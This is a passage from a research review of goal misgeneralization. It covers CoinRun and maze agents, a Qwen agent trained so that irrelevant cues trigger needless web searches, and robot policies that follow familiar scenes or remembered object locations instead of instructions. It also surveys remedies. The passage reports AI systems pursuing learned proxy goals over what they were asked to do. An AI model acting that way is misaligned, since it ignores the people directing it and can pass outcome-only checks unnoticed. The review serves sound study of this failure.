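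When a detour to the key takes extra steps, as it can in the map with no door, the instruction and the key truly conflict. The agent mostly followed the instruction. It left the key alone in 83% of episodes, and 97.2% of its moves were on a shortest path. The 75% figure covers only the few moves that were not on a shortest path, and a random wrong move would often lead towards the key anyway.

The researchers conjecture that the agent associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. If so, the mismatch rate of this correlate is unknown. The prompt could also explain the effect. It described how keys and doors work even when the map had no door, stated that the agent had to pick up the key before opening a door, and reported at every step whether the agent was carrying a key. An agent might reasonably take this as a hint that the key mattered. Replacing the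 key with an arbitrary symbol, or removing the passage about doors, would show whether the old association or the prompt was responsible. The model also ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have reduced the effect.

### Irrelevant text and the choice of tool

For a language model, a correlate can already have a meaning before the experiment begins. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by planting correlates in reinforcement learning. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that could call a web search or run Python code. It was trained on 500 factual questions, where search is useful, and 500 maths problems, where Python is useful. A second language model checked each final answer, and a correct answer earned a reward of 1. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several attempts at each question and reinforces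 those that did better than the others.

In each training run, one irrelevant piece of text accompanied every factual question and no maths problem. One such cue was a label that looked like an entry in a web index, another was a tag with the word "reference", and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. After training, Yang and colleagues gave the agent the same maths problems with and without the cue. The measure is

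Δ = share of calls to search with the cue − share of calls to search without it

The question stays the same, so any difference comes from the cue. The maths problems came from DeepMath, which was also the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the agent had not trained on.

| Cue in training | Maths test | Search without the cue | Search with the cue | Δ, in points |
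|---|---|---|---|---|
| web-index label | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | +19.9 |
| web-index label | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | +39.2 |
| "reference" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | +7.7 |
| "reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | +20.1 |
| answer-format instruction | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | +21.7 |
| answer-format instruction | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | +9.5 |

The cues had almost no effect on the model before training, or on a model trained on the same questions without them (Δ between −0.3 and +1.8 points). The effect therefore came from training with the cues, not from their wording alone.

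The test is a true conflict, because the problem requires calculation and the cue prompts a search. But unlike a mouse that must choose between the cheese and the corner, this agent can search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. With the web-index label on GSM8K, it searched in 40.1% of cases. Its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label, so scoring only the final answer would have missed the failure almost entirely.

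### Which cues the agent picked up

Yang and colleagues also ran the experiment the other way round, attaching cues that suggested programming, such as the first line of a Python script, to the maths problems. On factual questions, these cues did not increase Python use above the level of the controls. The researchers propose that the results differed because a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed at 45% to 50%.

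The cues in the two experiments also differed in meaning, so the team swapped them:

- Programming cues attached to the factual questions raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points, although the agent had learned to search.
- Search-related cues attached to the maths problems changed Python use on factual questions by between −1.2 and +2.2 points.

The first result is good evidence that the text's meaning matters, because the same amount of pairing with the same tool had a much smaller effect when the text had nothing to do with searching.

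The evidence for competence is weaker, because the experiments include only one tool that the agent learned to use well and one that it did not. Search and Python also differ in other ways. The untrained model already solved about 90% of the GSM8K problems, so it had less need for a tool in maths, whereas training more than doubled its accuracy on factual questions in most runs. The cue may become linked to a tool when training greatly increases the use of that tool, whether or not the agent becomes competent with it. Testing a second tool that the agent learns to use well would help separate the two explanations.

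The team also varied how reliably the answer-format cue went with factual questions. They used separate training runs in which 50% to 100% of the examples with the cue were of the kind that called for a search:

| Examples with the cue that called for search | Δ on DeepMath | Δ on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
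| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The cue still influenced the agent when one in five of the examples that carried it was a counterexample. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2% of levels greatly improved behaviour. One likely reason for the difference is that a CoinRun agent that misses the coin loses the whole reward, while an agent that searches needlessly often loses nothing. Consistent with this, when Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that a language model judged unnecessary, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of maths problems, with or without the cue.

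The effect on accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation, because the answer-format cue did reduce it. On GSM8K, the agent trained with a perfect correlation solved 81.6% of problems with the cue and 93.4% without it. The short training may also have contributed. It lasted 30 steps of 64 questions each, so the agent saw each question only about twice and had few chances to learn from the counterexamples.

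The apparent threshold between 70% and 80% is uncertain because Yang and colleagues trained one agent with one seed at each level, and retraining can change which cue an agent follows. They leave open whether the threshold would hold for other cues and longer training.

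## Robot policies: the instruction against the familiar scene and the familiar place

A robot that reaches for the wrong object has usually failed, whereas a language-model agent that runs a needless search can still give the right answer. Vision-language-action models are given their goal as a written instruction. In the recordings they learn from, the instruction often correlates with the scene, if that scene always came with the same task, and with a location, if the requested object always stood there. A robot that follows the scene does the same thing whatever the instruction. The error is easier to miss when a robot goes to the remembered location, because its movements still change with the instruction.

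### How a robot policy learns from demonstrations

Developers usually build a robot policy by taking a vision-language model, a network already trained to relate pictures and text, and training it further on demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and each recording contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's movements. The network learns to predict the next few movements from the current images and the instruction.

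Several models, including π0.5, do this by flow matching. For each training example, the algorithm takes a recorded sequence of movements a₁, draws a sequence of random numbers a₀, and blends the two:

a_t = (1 − t) a₀ + t a₁

Here t is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend, the images and the instruction, and outputs a direction v. Training reduces the squared error

|v − (a₁ − a₀)|²

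so that v comes to point from the random numbers towards the recorded movements. When the robot is working, the network starts from random numbers and follows the predicted direction in small steps until it has a usable sequence. In its LIBERO version, π0.5 plans ten movements, carries out five, and plans again from new images.

The training error depends only on how closely the predicted movements match the recorded ones. If the images already identify the task, a network can reduce this error just as far while ignoring the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LangForce* that the images do identify the task in most robot data, because operators repeat one task in a fixed scene. When a cabinet is in the picture, for example, the instruction is nearly always "open the cabinet".

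They express the problem as an inequality. H(ℓ | v) measures, in bits, how uncertain the instruction ℓ remains once the scene v is known. I(ℓ; a | v) measures how much the instruction and the movements a reveal about each other, given the scene. The second quantity can't exceed the first:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The right-hand side is easy to work out for a single scene:

- one task: 0 bits;
- three tasks with 20, 1 and 1 demonstrations, as in the drinks scene of Fang and colleagues: 0.53 bits;
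- three equally common tasks: 1.58 bits;
- ten equally common tasks: 3.32 bits.

Lian and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that, when the value is near zero, the model can't learn any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already provides. The inequality describes the demonstrations, and a network that followed the instruction would fit them just as well. The data remove any reward for reading the instruction, so this is a case of underspecification. Whether the network follows the instruction then depends on other influences, such as what it learned about language beforehand. Fang and colleagues mention another possible influence, which is that the input contains only a few dozen text tokens but hundreds or thousands of image tokens.

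### Benchmarks that a model can solve without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained a model without instructions and compared it with one of the same design that had them, to find out how much of a task a model can infer from the scene. Both used Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They tested both on 24 tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark and on the four task groups in LIBERO.

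| Tasks | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Each model ran 1,200 episodes on RoboCasa, 50 per task, and chance alone could produce a gap of 3.2 points. In LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Long groups, each scene is paired with one task. But the ten tasks in the Goal group all share one scene, so a model without instructions has to guess, and its 9.8% success rate is close to the one in ten expected from guessing.

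These results show that a model can score high on RoboCasa or LIBERO Object without using language, so a high score can't establish that a model uses language. The results don't show whether the full model uses its instructions. A model that used every instruction would also score about 48% on RoboCasa if its remaining failures came from clumsy grasping, and the gap to the model without instructions would be just as small. Lian and colleagues present their pilots as evidence that standard models often ignore language, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

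Their third pilot even counts somewhat against that reading. They trained on two sets of real-world recordings and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the recordings. The training error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these figures comparable, although the first is over 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, the model without instructions succeeded in almost no episodes, while the standard model of the same design succeeded in 55.2%. The instructions must therefore have made a considerable difference to the standard model, either during training or while it acted.

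A more direct test is to remove the instructions from a model that learned with them, as Fang and colleagues did with π0.5 on the Spatial tasks. They also ran the test on the other LIBERO groups and on two more models, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. The three models scored nearly the same with instructions but clearly differ in how much they need them. Part of each drop may come from novelty, because an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input. The test also doesn't show which cue a model follows when the instruction conflicts with the familiar scene.

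### LIBERO-CF: familiar scenes with new instructions

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to set the instruction against the familiar scene. They kept the LIBERO scenes and wrote a different but feasible instruction for each, such as a request for an object that had only been part of the background. The benchmark has 50 tasks in four groups. The Spatial and Object groups ask for other objects in the scene, the Long group has multi-step instructions, and the out-of-distribution group uses objects that were not in the models' LIBERO training. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5 and X-VLA, a smaller model with 0.9 billion parameters.

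Each cell gives two success rates, first for the task in the instruction and then for the scene's familiar task:

| Group | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1.1% / 80.7% | 34.4% / 19.1% | 24.4% / 56.9% | 3.2% / 58.9% |
| Object | 0.0% / 97.6% | 0.0% / 45.0% | 5.8% / 66.8% | 0.0% / 50.2% |
| Long | 0.2% / 54.4% | 1.1% / 63.1% | 15.8% / 50.4% | 47.6% / 9.1% |
| Out of distribution | 0.1% / 81.7% | 2.7% / 52.9% | 6.9% / 69.6% | 4.4% / 38.8% |
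| Average | 0.4% / 78.6% | 9.6% / 45.0% | 13.2% / 60.9% | 13.8% / 39.3% |

On average, every model completed the familiar task far more often than the one in the instruction, though π0 in the Spatial group and X-VLA in the Long group were exceptions. OpenVLA-OFT, whose performance fell least when the instruction was removed, hardly responded to a new instruction. Fang and colleagues say the severity of this failure depends on a model's design and training.

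Some of the low scores reflect a lack of skill. Removing the familiar object from the Spatial scenes more than doubled π0.5's success rate, but OpenVLA-OFT's reached only 14.4%, up from 1.1%, so it failed the new task in most episodes even with the old target gone.

The tests on a physical robot also show why it matters to record which wrong object the robot takes. Fang and colleagues placed three cans of corn on a table, on a plate and in a bowl, and π0.5 learned mainly to pick up the one on the table. Asked for the can on the plate or in the bowl, it reached for a wrong can in 7 of 20 trials, but never for the practised one. It confused the plate with the bowl, which is a language or perception error rather than a return to the practised task. By contrast, in a scene with a cup, a Rubik's cube and a basketball, where π0.5 had practised only the cup, Fang and colleagues attribute four of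 its five failures on the cube to the practised task.

The order of the steps can also be a correlate. After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, π0.5 often kept to that order when the instruction reversed it. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the model frequently added the banana too. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* measured a similar effect in simulation. Three models learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink, and completed these sequences in 40% to 75% of episodes. When told to pack fries and then a drink, π0.5 succeeded in 5% of episodes, GR00T-N1.6 in 15% and Being-H0.5 in 0%. The paper attributes the drop to a tendency to reach for the burger first, because every training sequence had started that way.

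### A colour word that triggers a movement

The same study found a different kind of error in its colour and position test, in which a red object and a blue one stood one above the other. In training, "red" had accompanied a downward movement, but in the test with colour words the red object was at the top.

| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
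| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

Each figure is the share of trials in which the robot grasped the right object. All the figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials per instruction. If so, 5% is one success, and the true rate could be as high as about 25%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* explains GR00T-N1.6's scores by a direct link from words to movements, in which "red" triggers a downward reach whatever the camera shows. This is the side rule from the red and blue room, and it accounts for every score in the row. "Top" and "bottom" each call for the same movement in every layout, so a robot that has tied each word to a movement gets them all right. "Red" and "blue" call for different movements when the objects change places, and the robot gets nearly all of them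 wrong. The perfect score on position words is therefore no evidence that the model checks the instruction against the picture.

The experiment doesn't show whether the policy memorized a movement or a place, because moving down and going to the lower position are the same action in this setup. It also covers only one task. Being-H0.5's preference for the top object carried over to the colour words.

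### Where six models reach when the object has moved

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, used two tests on LIBERO Object to separate the effect of the scene from that of the remembered place. The six models tested were OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST (a variant of π0), π0.5, and the smaller SmolVLA and TurboVLA. Each episode's single outcome was the object nearest the gripper when it first closed.

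The first test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. π0.5 went to the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and to the moved object in 42.

This test can't show why the arm went to the old place, because that place is both where the requested object usually stood and where the robot always went in that scene. So in the second test, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. They chose five scenes in which three places were distinct: the place of the scene's usual task, the newly requested object's place in its own training scenes, and its current place.

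| Model | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly followed the scene, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. The three π models responded to the instruction but went to where the requested object used to be, which the team calls an instruction shortcut. π0.5 closed on the requested object twice, and no other model did.

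The results also fit what Fang and colleagues found when they removed the instruction on LIBERO Object. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate barely changed, from 98.4% to 98.2%, as we would expect of a model that takes its task from the scene. The success rate of π0, which needs the instruction to select a place, fell from 98.8% to 26.8%.

These results seem to conflict with LIBERO-CF, where π0 touched the familiar target in 59.4% of Object episodes, because in the table above π0 never went to the place of the usual task. The reason is probably that LIBERO Object puts every task's target at one of only two places. When a new request names an object that used to sit where the scene's usual target sits, a robot that goes to the remembered place grasps the familiar target and appears to follow the scene. If this happened in about half of the requests, it would account for most of the 59.4%. This explanation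 is conjecture, but sorting LIBERO-CF's instructions by whether the two places coincide would test it.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* reports the same bias toward a familiar place in a physical robot. The paper trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of putting fruit in a basket. When a target was moved to a new position, the arm still grasped at coordinates memorized in training. The paper gives no success rates for this observation.

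### Why a change of behaviour is not enough

A common check on instruction following is whether a robot does something else when the instruction changes. π0 would pass this check. In the scenes where Zhang and colleagues asked for a different object, it never went to the place of the usual task, so it would score 0 out of 200 for carrying out the familiar task. It would also score 0 out of 200 for reaching the requested object.

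The colour test gives an even more misleading picture. Suppose that every miss in that test was a grasp at the other object. Then we can work out how often each model chose the upper object after each word, and how much the word changed its choice:

| Model | Upper object after "red" | Upper object after "blue" | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
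| π0.5 | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Being-H0.5 | 95% | 55% | 40 points |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 5% | 95% | 90 points |

GR00T-N1.6 is the most responsive of the three models when measured only by whether its choice changes. But its choice changes in the wrong direction, and it picks the wrong object almost every time.

Different tests separate different rules:

| Test | Robot that follows the scene | Robot that follows the remembered place | Robot that follows the object |
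|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction | still does the usual task | no longer knows where to go | no longer knows where to go |
| Ask for another object in the same scene | goes to the usual task's place | goes to the other object's old place | goes to the other object |
| Move the requested object | goes to the old place | goes to the old place | goes to the object |

The three robots go to three different destinations only in the middle test, and only if the experimenter chooses the layout carefully. If the other object is where it was in training, a robot that goes to the remembered place will reach it and look as competent as one that found it in the image.

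### Whether the model can still find the object

A robot may return to an old place because it has lost the ability to locate the object by its name. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* argues for this explanation. Robots need fast responses, so developers use small networks and low-resolution images, and the paper tests the effects of both on a vision-language model, InternVL-3.5. On a test of finding places in a picture, the score fell from 27.5 with 8 billion parameters to 6.0 with 2 billion. Training on a mixture of picture-and-text data and robot data raised it to 29.5, but it dropped to 7.5 with a single image of 224 by 224 pixels. These measurements come from a different model, so they show how the ability could disappear but don't establish that the robot models in the behavioural tests had lost it.

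Zhang and colleagues measured attention inside the robot models. The models are transformers, which divide images, text and planned movements into tokens and use attention to weight the information each token takes from the others. In π0.5, averaged over nine objects that the team had moved, attention from the tokens of an object's name to the part of the picture showing the object was 6.4 times the average for the whole picture. It fell to 1.3 times when the instruction named a different object. In π0 it was 0.8 times even for the right name. So π0.5 seems to locate the moved object but still reaches for the old place most of the time.

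The two models already differed before LIBERO training, in the general-purpose versions that their developers had trained on robot data. π0.5's earlier training included a large amount of non-robot data, which may have preserved the ability, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Even in π0.5, the name "BBQ sauce" drew no more attention to the bottle than the names of other objects did, so the robot's failure on that bottle probably has a different cause from its failure on the milk or the soup.

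High attention doesn't prove that the information affects the arm. To find out whether it does, the team had to intervene.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the planned movements by two routes. In the first, the image tokens attend to the instruction, and the action tokens, which represent the planned movements, then attend to the image tokens. This route can link an object's name to its position in the picture. In the second, the action tokens attend to the instruction directly.

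Zhang and colleagues blocked each route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero, while the images and the instruction stayed the same. If the model doesn't use its knowledge of where the object is, blocking the route through the image should change nothing. If the direct route carries the remembered place, blocking it should send the arm to the object more often. They ran 200 episodes for each condition in the test with the swapped objects:

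| Blocked route | Closed on the moved object | Closed at the old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Zhang and colleagues didn't credit grasps of the requested object in two of the five tasks, because the swap had put it where the robot had practised grasping other objects. In the remaining 120 episodes, blocking the direct route raised the rate of credited grasps from 24% to 53%. The exclusion also explains how the robot could complete the task 81 times with only 64 credited grasps.

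Blocking the direct route and blocking the image route had opposite effects, which is good evidence that π0.5 uses the object's position and that the direct route interferes with this. General damage to the network is an unlikely explanation, because in the original scenes π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked and in 213 of 250 with the image route blocked. The effects on moved objects also reappeared when the team repeated the test with 250 episodes per condition. Either route leads to the right spot in the original scenes, so training did little to favor one over the other.

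The team gave the two routes different instructions to see what the direct route carries. In a test with the orange juice, the image tokens read the correct instruction and the action tokens read a request for a second object. The arm went to the second object's old place in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the action tokens read the correct instruction or none. When the image tokens read no instruction, the arm went there in all 50 episodes if the action tokens read the second request, and in 30 if they read no instruction either.

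The direct route explains only part of this behavior. With both routes blocked, no information from the instruction can reach the arm, yet π0.5 still closed its gripper at the old place in 86 of 200 episodes. In this test the old place is also where the scene's usual task happens, so π0.5 appears to have a scene shortcut as well, which its response to the instruction partly hides.

The diagnosis doesn't carry over to π0 either. With the direct route blocked, π0 still went to the old place in 198 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route moved many of its grasps, but to the other practised place instead of the object. π0's memory of places therefore seems to travel at least partly through the image tokens, and blocking the direct route can't reveal knowledge of the object's position that the model lacks. The remedy that Zhang and colleagues based on the two-route diagnosis barely helped π0.

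### How far the object has moved

Distance affects the outcome too. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues moved three objects to new positions and left their old places empty:

| Distance moved | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 20 cm | 100% | 80% | 42.5% |
| 20 to 30 cm | 55% | 50% | 0% |
| over 30 cm | 24% | 3% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of episodes in which the robot's first grasp was on the moved object. The figures come from 40 episodes per model in each of the two shorter ranges and 100 per model in the longest.

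In π0.5, the action tokens attend less to the object as the gripper gets further from it, especially through the wrist camera. The researchers suggest that the remembered place determines the general direction of the reach, and that vision then corrects the last few centimetres. That would explain why even π0, whose name attention doesn't follow the object, can grasp one that has moved only a little. Similarly, the mouse in the cheese maze was more likely to take cheese near its usual corner. The result of a conflict test on a robot can therefore depend on how far the object has moved, and a benchmark that moves objects by a hand's width may miss the failure.

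## Changes to training and inference that make the goal cue win

A robot that reaches for an object's previous location usually learned from recordings in which the object was never anywhere else. The most direct remedy is to change the training data so that the cue it relied on sometimes fails to predict the goal. Developers can add these exceptions themselves or have a program search for them. They can also leave the training unchanged and correct the agent's behaviour while it acts.

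### Exceptions in the training data

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different percentages of levels. Agents trained with random placement in just 2% of levels ran past the coin much less often, and higher percentages reduced the failure further. At 2%, an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most a fiftieth of its reward, so in this game a small loss of reward was enough to change what the network learned.

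The maze agent relied on location for longer. In training, the cheese could be anywhere in a block of squares at the upper right, which the team widened from size 1 to size 16. They then tested each agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Performance improved as the block grew, but the agents kept using location until the block was quite large.

These results conflict less than they seem to. When the cheese moves only within a small block, heading for the upper right is still a good start in every maze. The random coins in CoinRun could be anywhere the character could reach, so no rule based on location covered them. A few exceptions spread over the whole level may therefore do more to make the agent follow the goal cue than many exceptions close to the usual place, although this compares two different games.

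The 2% figure isn't a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which the proxy goal and the true goal call for different behaviour, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They used three grid-world tasks:

- Cheese in the Corner, where the cheese usually lies in the top left corner of a maze;
- Cheese on a Dish, where the cheese usually lies on a dish that the mouse can also see;
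- Keys and Chests, where the mouse earns rewards for opening chests, and chests usually outnumber keys.

The first agents were trained by domain randomisation, the standard method, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix. They pursued the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. Much longer training made them only slightly more robust in the dish task. An agent loses the whole reward whether it misses the cheese or the coin, so the loss per episode can't explain why one game needs 2% and another 10%.

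Longer training episodes can also include cases where the feature no longer predicts the goal. In the grid world of Shah and colleagues, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields even when there were no monsters and the shields were useless. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes.

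Fang and colleagues measured the effect on robots of adding one or two demonstrations of each neglected task to 20 demonstrations of the usual one. In 10 trials on each of four neglected tasks, π0.5 succeeded 3 times out of 40 with no extra demonstrations, 8 times with one per task and 22 times with two. Part of this gain probably comes from practising the movements rather than from breaking the link between scene and task, because the robot had to learn how to do each task as well as when to do it.

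### Training on the levels with the most regret

Adding exceptions by hand requires the designer to know the correlate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a kind of training that searches for the exceptions by itself. It relies on regret, which is the difference between what the best policy would earn in a level and what the current policy earns there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is a level, V is the expected reward with later rewards discounted, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner. If the cheese is there, the mouse earns as much as possible and its regret is 0. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse earns nothing, so its regret is the discounted reward for the best route, say 0.9.

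If the cheese is away from its usual place in 1% of mazes, the mouse's average regret is only 0.009, which ordinary training may never remove. Minimax-regret training uses an adversary, a part of the algorithm that picks the levels with the highest regret. For this mouse, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese away from its usual place, so the average regret during training would rise to 0.9 and training would push the mouse strongly to change.

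An adversary that picked the levels with the lowest reward would not work as well as one that picked the levels with the highest regret. It could fill the training with mazes that have no route to the cheese, where every policy gets no reward. The regret in those mazes is 0 because even the best policy fails.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization for any change in the mix of levels. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix after deployment. If the agent sees only part of the level, even the best policy may have some unavoidable regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

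The proof assumes that training comes close to this optimum, which existing algorithms don't always achieve. The team tested two of them. Robust prioritized level replay alternates between sampling new levels from the ordinary mix to estimate their regret and training the agent on a buffer of the levels with the highest regret. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the buffered levels and keeps any new versions with high regret.

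| Task | Ordinary sampling succeeds from | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% distinguishing levels | all versions succeed at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | succeeds at lower shares than ordinary sampling |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | depends on how the algorithm estimates regret |

The strongest version combined ACCEL with exact regret values and was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000. A separate program solved each maze to get these values. That is possible in a small grid world but not in most real tasks, where nobody can compute the best attainable reward.

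The practical alternative estimates regret by treating the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level as the best possible one. This failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary sampling. The distinguishing levels have many keys and few chests, so the agent rarely earns a high reward there by chance. Suppose opening every chest would earn 3, but the agent has never earned more than 1 and still averages 1. Its true regret is 2, but its estimated regret is 0, so the algorithm drops a level the agent should have trained on.

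Neither algorithm could amplify levels that never occurred. In the main experiments, the edits did not turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones. When edits could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original mix contained none.

The method also assumes that the reward is correct in those rare levels. This is easy to ensure in a maze, because the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. In a more complex task, the reward may be wrong in situations the designer didn't anticipate. Regret-based training would then concentrate on those situations and reinforce the mistake.

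### Learning in the new levels without rewards

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary algorithm from Armstrong and colleagues, doesn't need rewards from levels that distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The agent first trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end and recorded which situations had earned a reward. It then explored, without reward, 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each.

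ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two hypotheses, that the reward had been for reaching the right-hand end or that it had been for getting the coin. Earlier work on image classifiers similarly trained several models to fit the same labelled data while relying on different features.

One agent, called "prudent", maximised the average of the two hypotheses, so it tried to do both. For the other agent, a person could choose the right hypothesis by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each, which supplies a single bit of information. The agent then trained in the new levels for 100,000 steps with the chosen hypothesis as its reward, compared with 200 million steps in the original training.

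| Agent | Coins collected in 50,000 new levels |
|---|---|
| scripted movement to the right | 55.50% |
| standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent | 65.42% |
| ACE, one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem and note that ACE's lead over the scripted baseline is more than four times the standard agent's. That ratio exaggerates ACE's improvement because the standard agent's lead was close to zero. If the standard agent collects coins only by accident, the accidental success rate b is 59.13%, and the corrected rate for ACE with feedback is (71.70 − 59.13) / (100 − 59.13), or about 31%. For the prudent agent it is about 15%. These figures are too low if the agents sometimes died on their way to the coin, but in any case ACE missed more than a quarter of the coins.

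In principle, choosing between two explanations takes much less work than scoring behaviour in every new situation. But the approach works only if the correct explanation is among the hypotheses, and Armstrong and colleagues don't disclose how ACE arrives at them. The agent also has to see images from the new kind of level before anyone relies on it there. The evidence comes from one game in which only two explanations mattered.

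### Asking a mentor for help

Trinh and colleagues left the policy unchanged and let it hand over control in unfamiliar situations. A standard CoinRun agent played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At any step, it could let an expert agent choose the next action. The expert had trained on such levels and stood in for a human supervisor.

Five of the rules for when to ask used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. One, for example, triggered a request when even the most likely action had a low probability. The researchers set the thresholds on the training levels. A threshold that would flag the most uncertain 20% of steps there led to requests in close to 20% of steps in the new levels. All five rules improved the results, even with few requests, and none was significantly better than the others.

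The agent was most uncertain at the far right wall, so most of its requests for the expert's help came after it had passed the coin. The expert then had to guide it back, if that was possible at all.

The team also tried an anomaly detector that scored how unusual each observation was. The detector clearly beat the five uncertainty rules when it was given the agent's internal representation, but only barely when it was given the raw image. An agent that asked for help at random moments did significantly better than the uncertainty rules and about as well as the anomaly detector, probably because many of its requests came early, when the expert could still steer it to the coin.

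Choosing better when to use the expert's actions would help a great deal. Controllers trained to do this in the new levels outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone. Trinh and colleagues treat them as a theoretical upper limit, because anyone who could train in the new levels would not need an expert's help.

This remedy takes up the mentor's time, which the experiment measured as the share of steps with a request but did not subtract from the reward. It also assumes the mentor knows the intended goal. It is weak in a cue conflict because the agent's uncertainty reveals the conflict only if its network registers both cues, and the CoinRun agent seems to register little about the coin.

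### New instructions for old recordings

For robots, the usual source of exceptions is a person recording more demonstrations, which is slow and expensive. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generated exceptions from existing recordings instead:

1. A program splits each recording at decision points, such as the start of a turn.
2. At each point, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large vision-language model, receives the camera image and proposes another instruction that the robot could have followed from there. It also supplies a simple command that fits, such as "turn left".
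3. A small policy that has learned only simple commands turns the command into a few movements.
4. The new instruction and movements join the training data as an alternative ending to the recording.

If a robot turned right into a hallway, for instance, an alternative might be to turn left towards a door. If a robot arm put corn in a pot, the alternative might be to put it on a plate that was in view. The same image then appears with several instructions and different movements, so a network that ignores the instruction can no longer fit the data.

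Glossop and colleagues trained a wheeled robot on 16,000 recordings plus 86,000 alternative movement sequences, and a robot arm on 60,000 recordings plus 500,000 alternatives. In 27 navigation tasks in an office, a kitchen and a park, adding the alternatives raised success by 27% compared with the same model trained without them. The researchers also say this roughly doubled the success rate. Both descriptions fit if the gain was 27 percentage points, from about a quarter of trials to about half.

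The robot arm improved by a similar amount on six tasks with distracting objects in view. Without distractors, the two models did about equally well. We would expect this pattern if the standard model had inferred its task from the scene. With several plausible tasks in view, it often wavered between them. The arm ran only 60 trials per model, so its true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 45 points.

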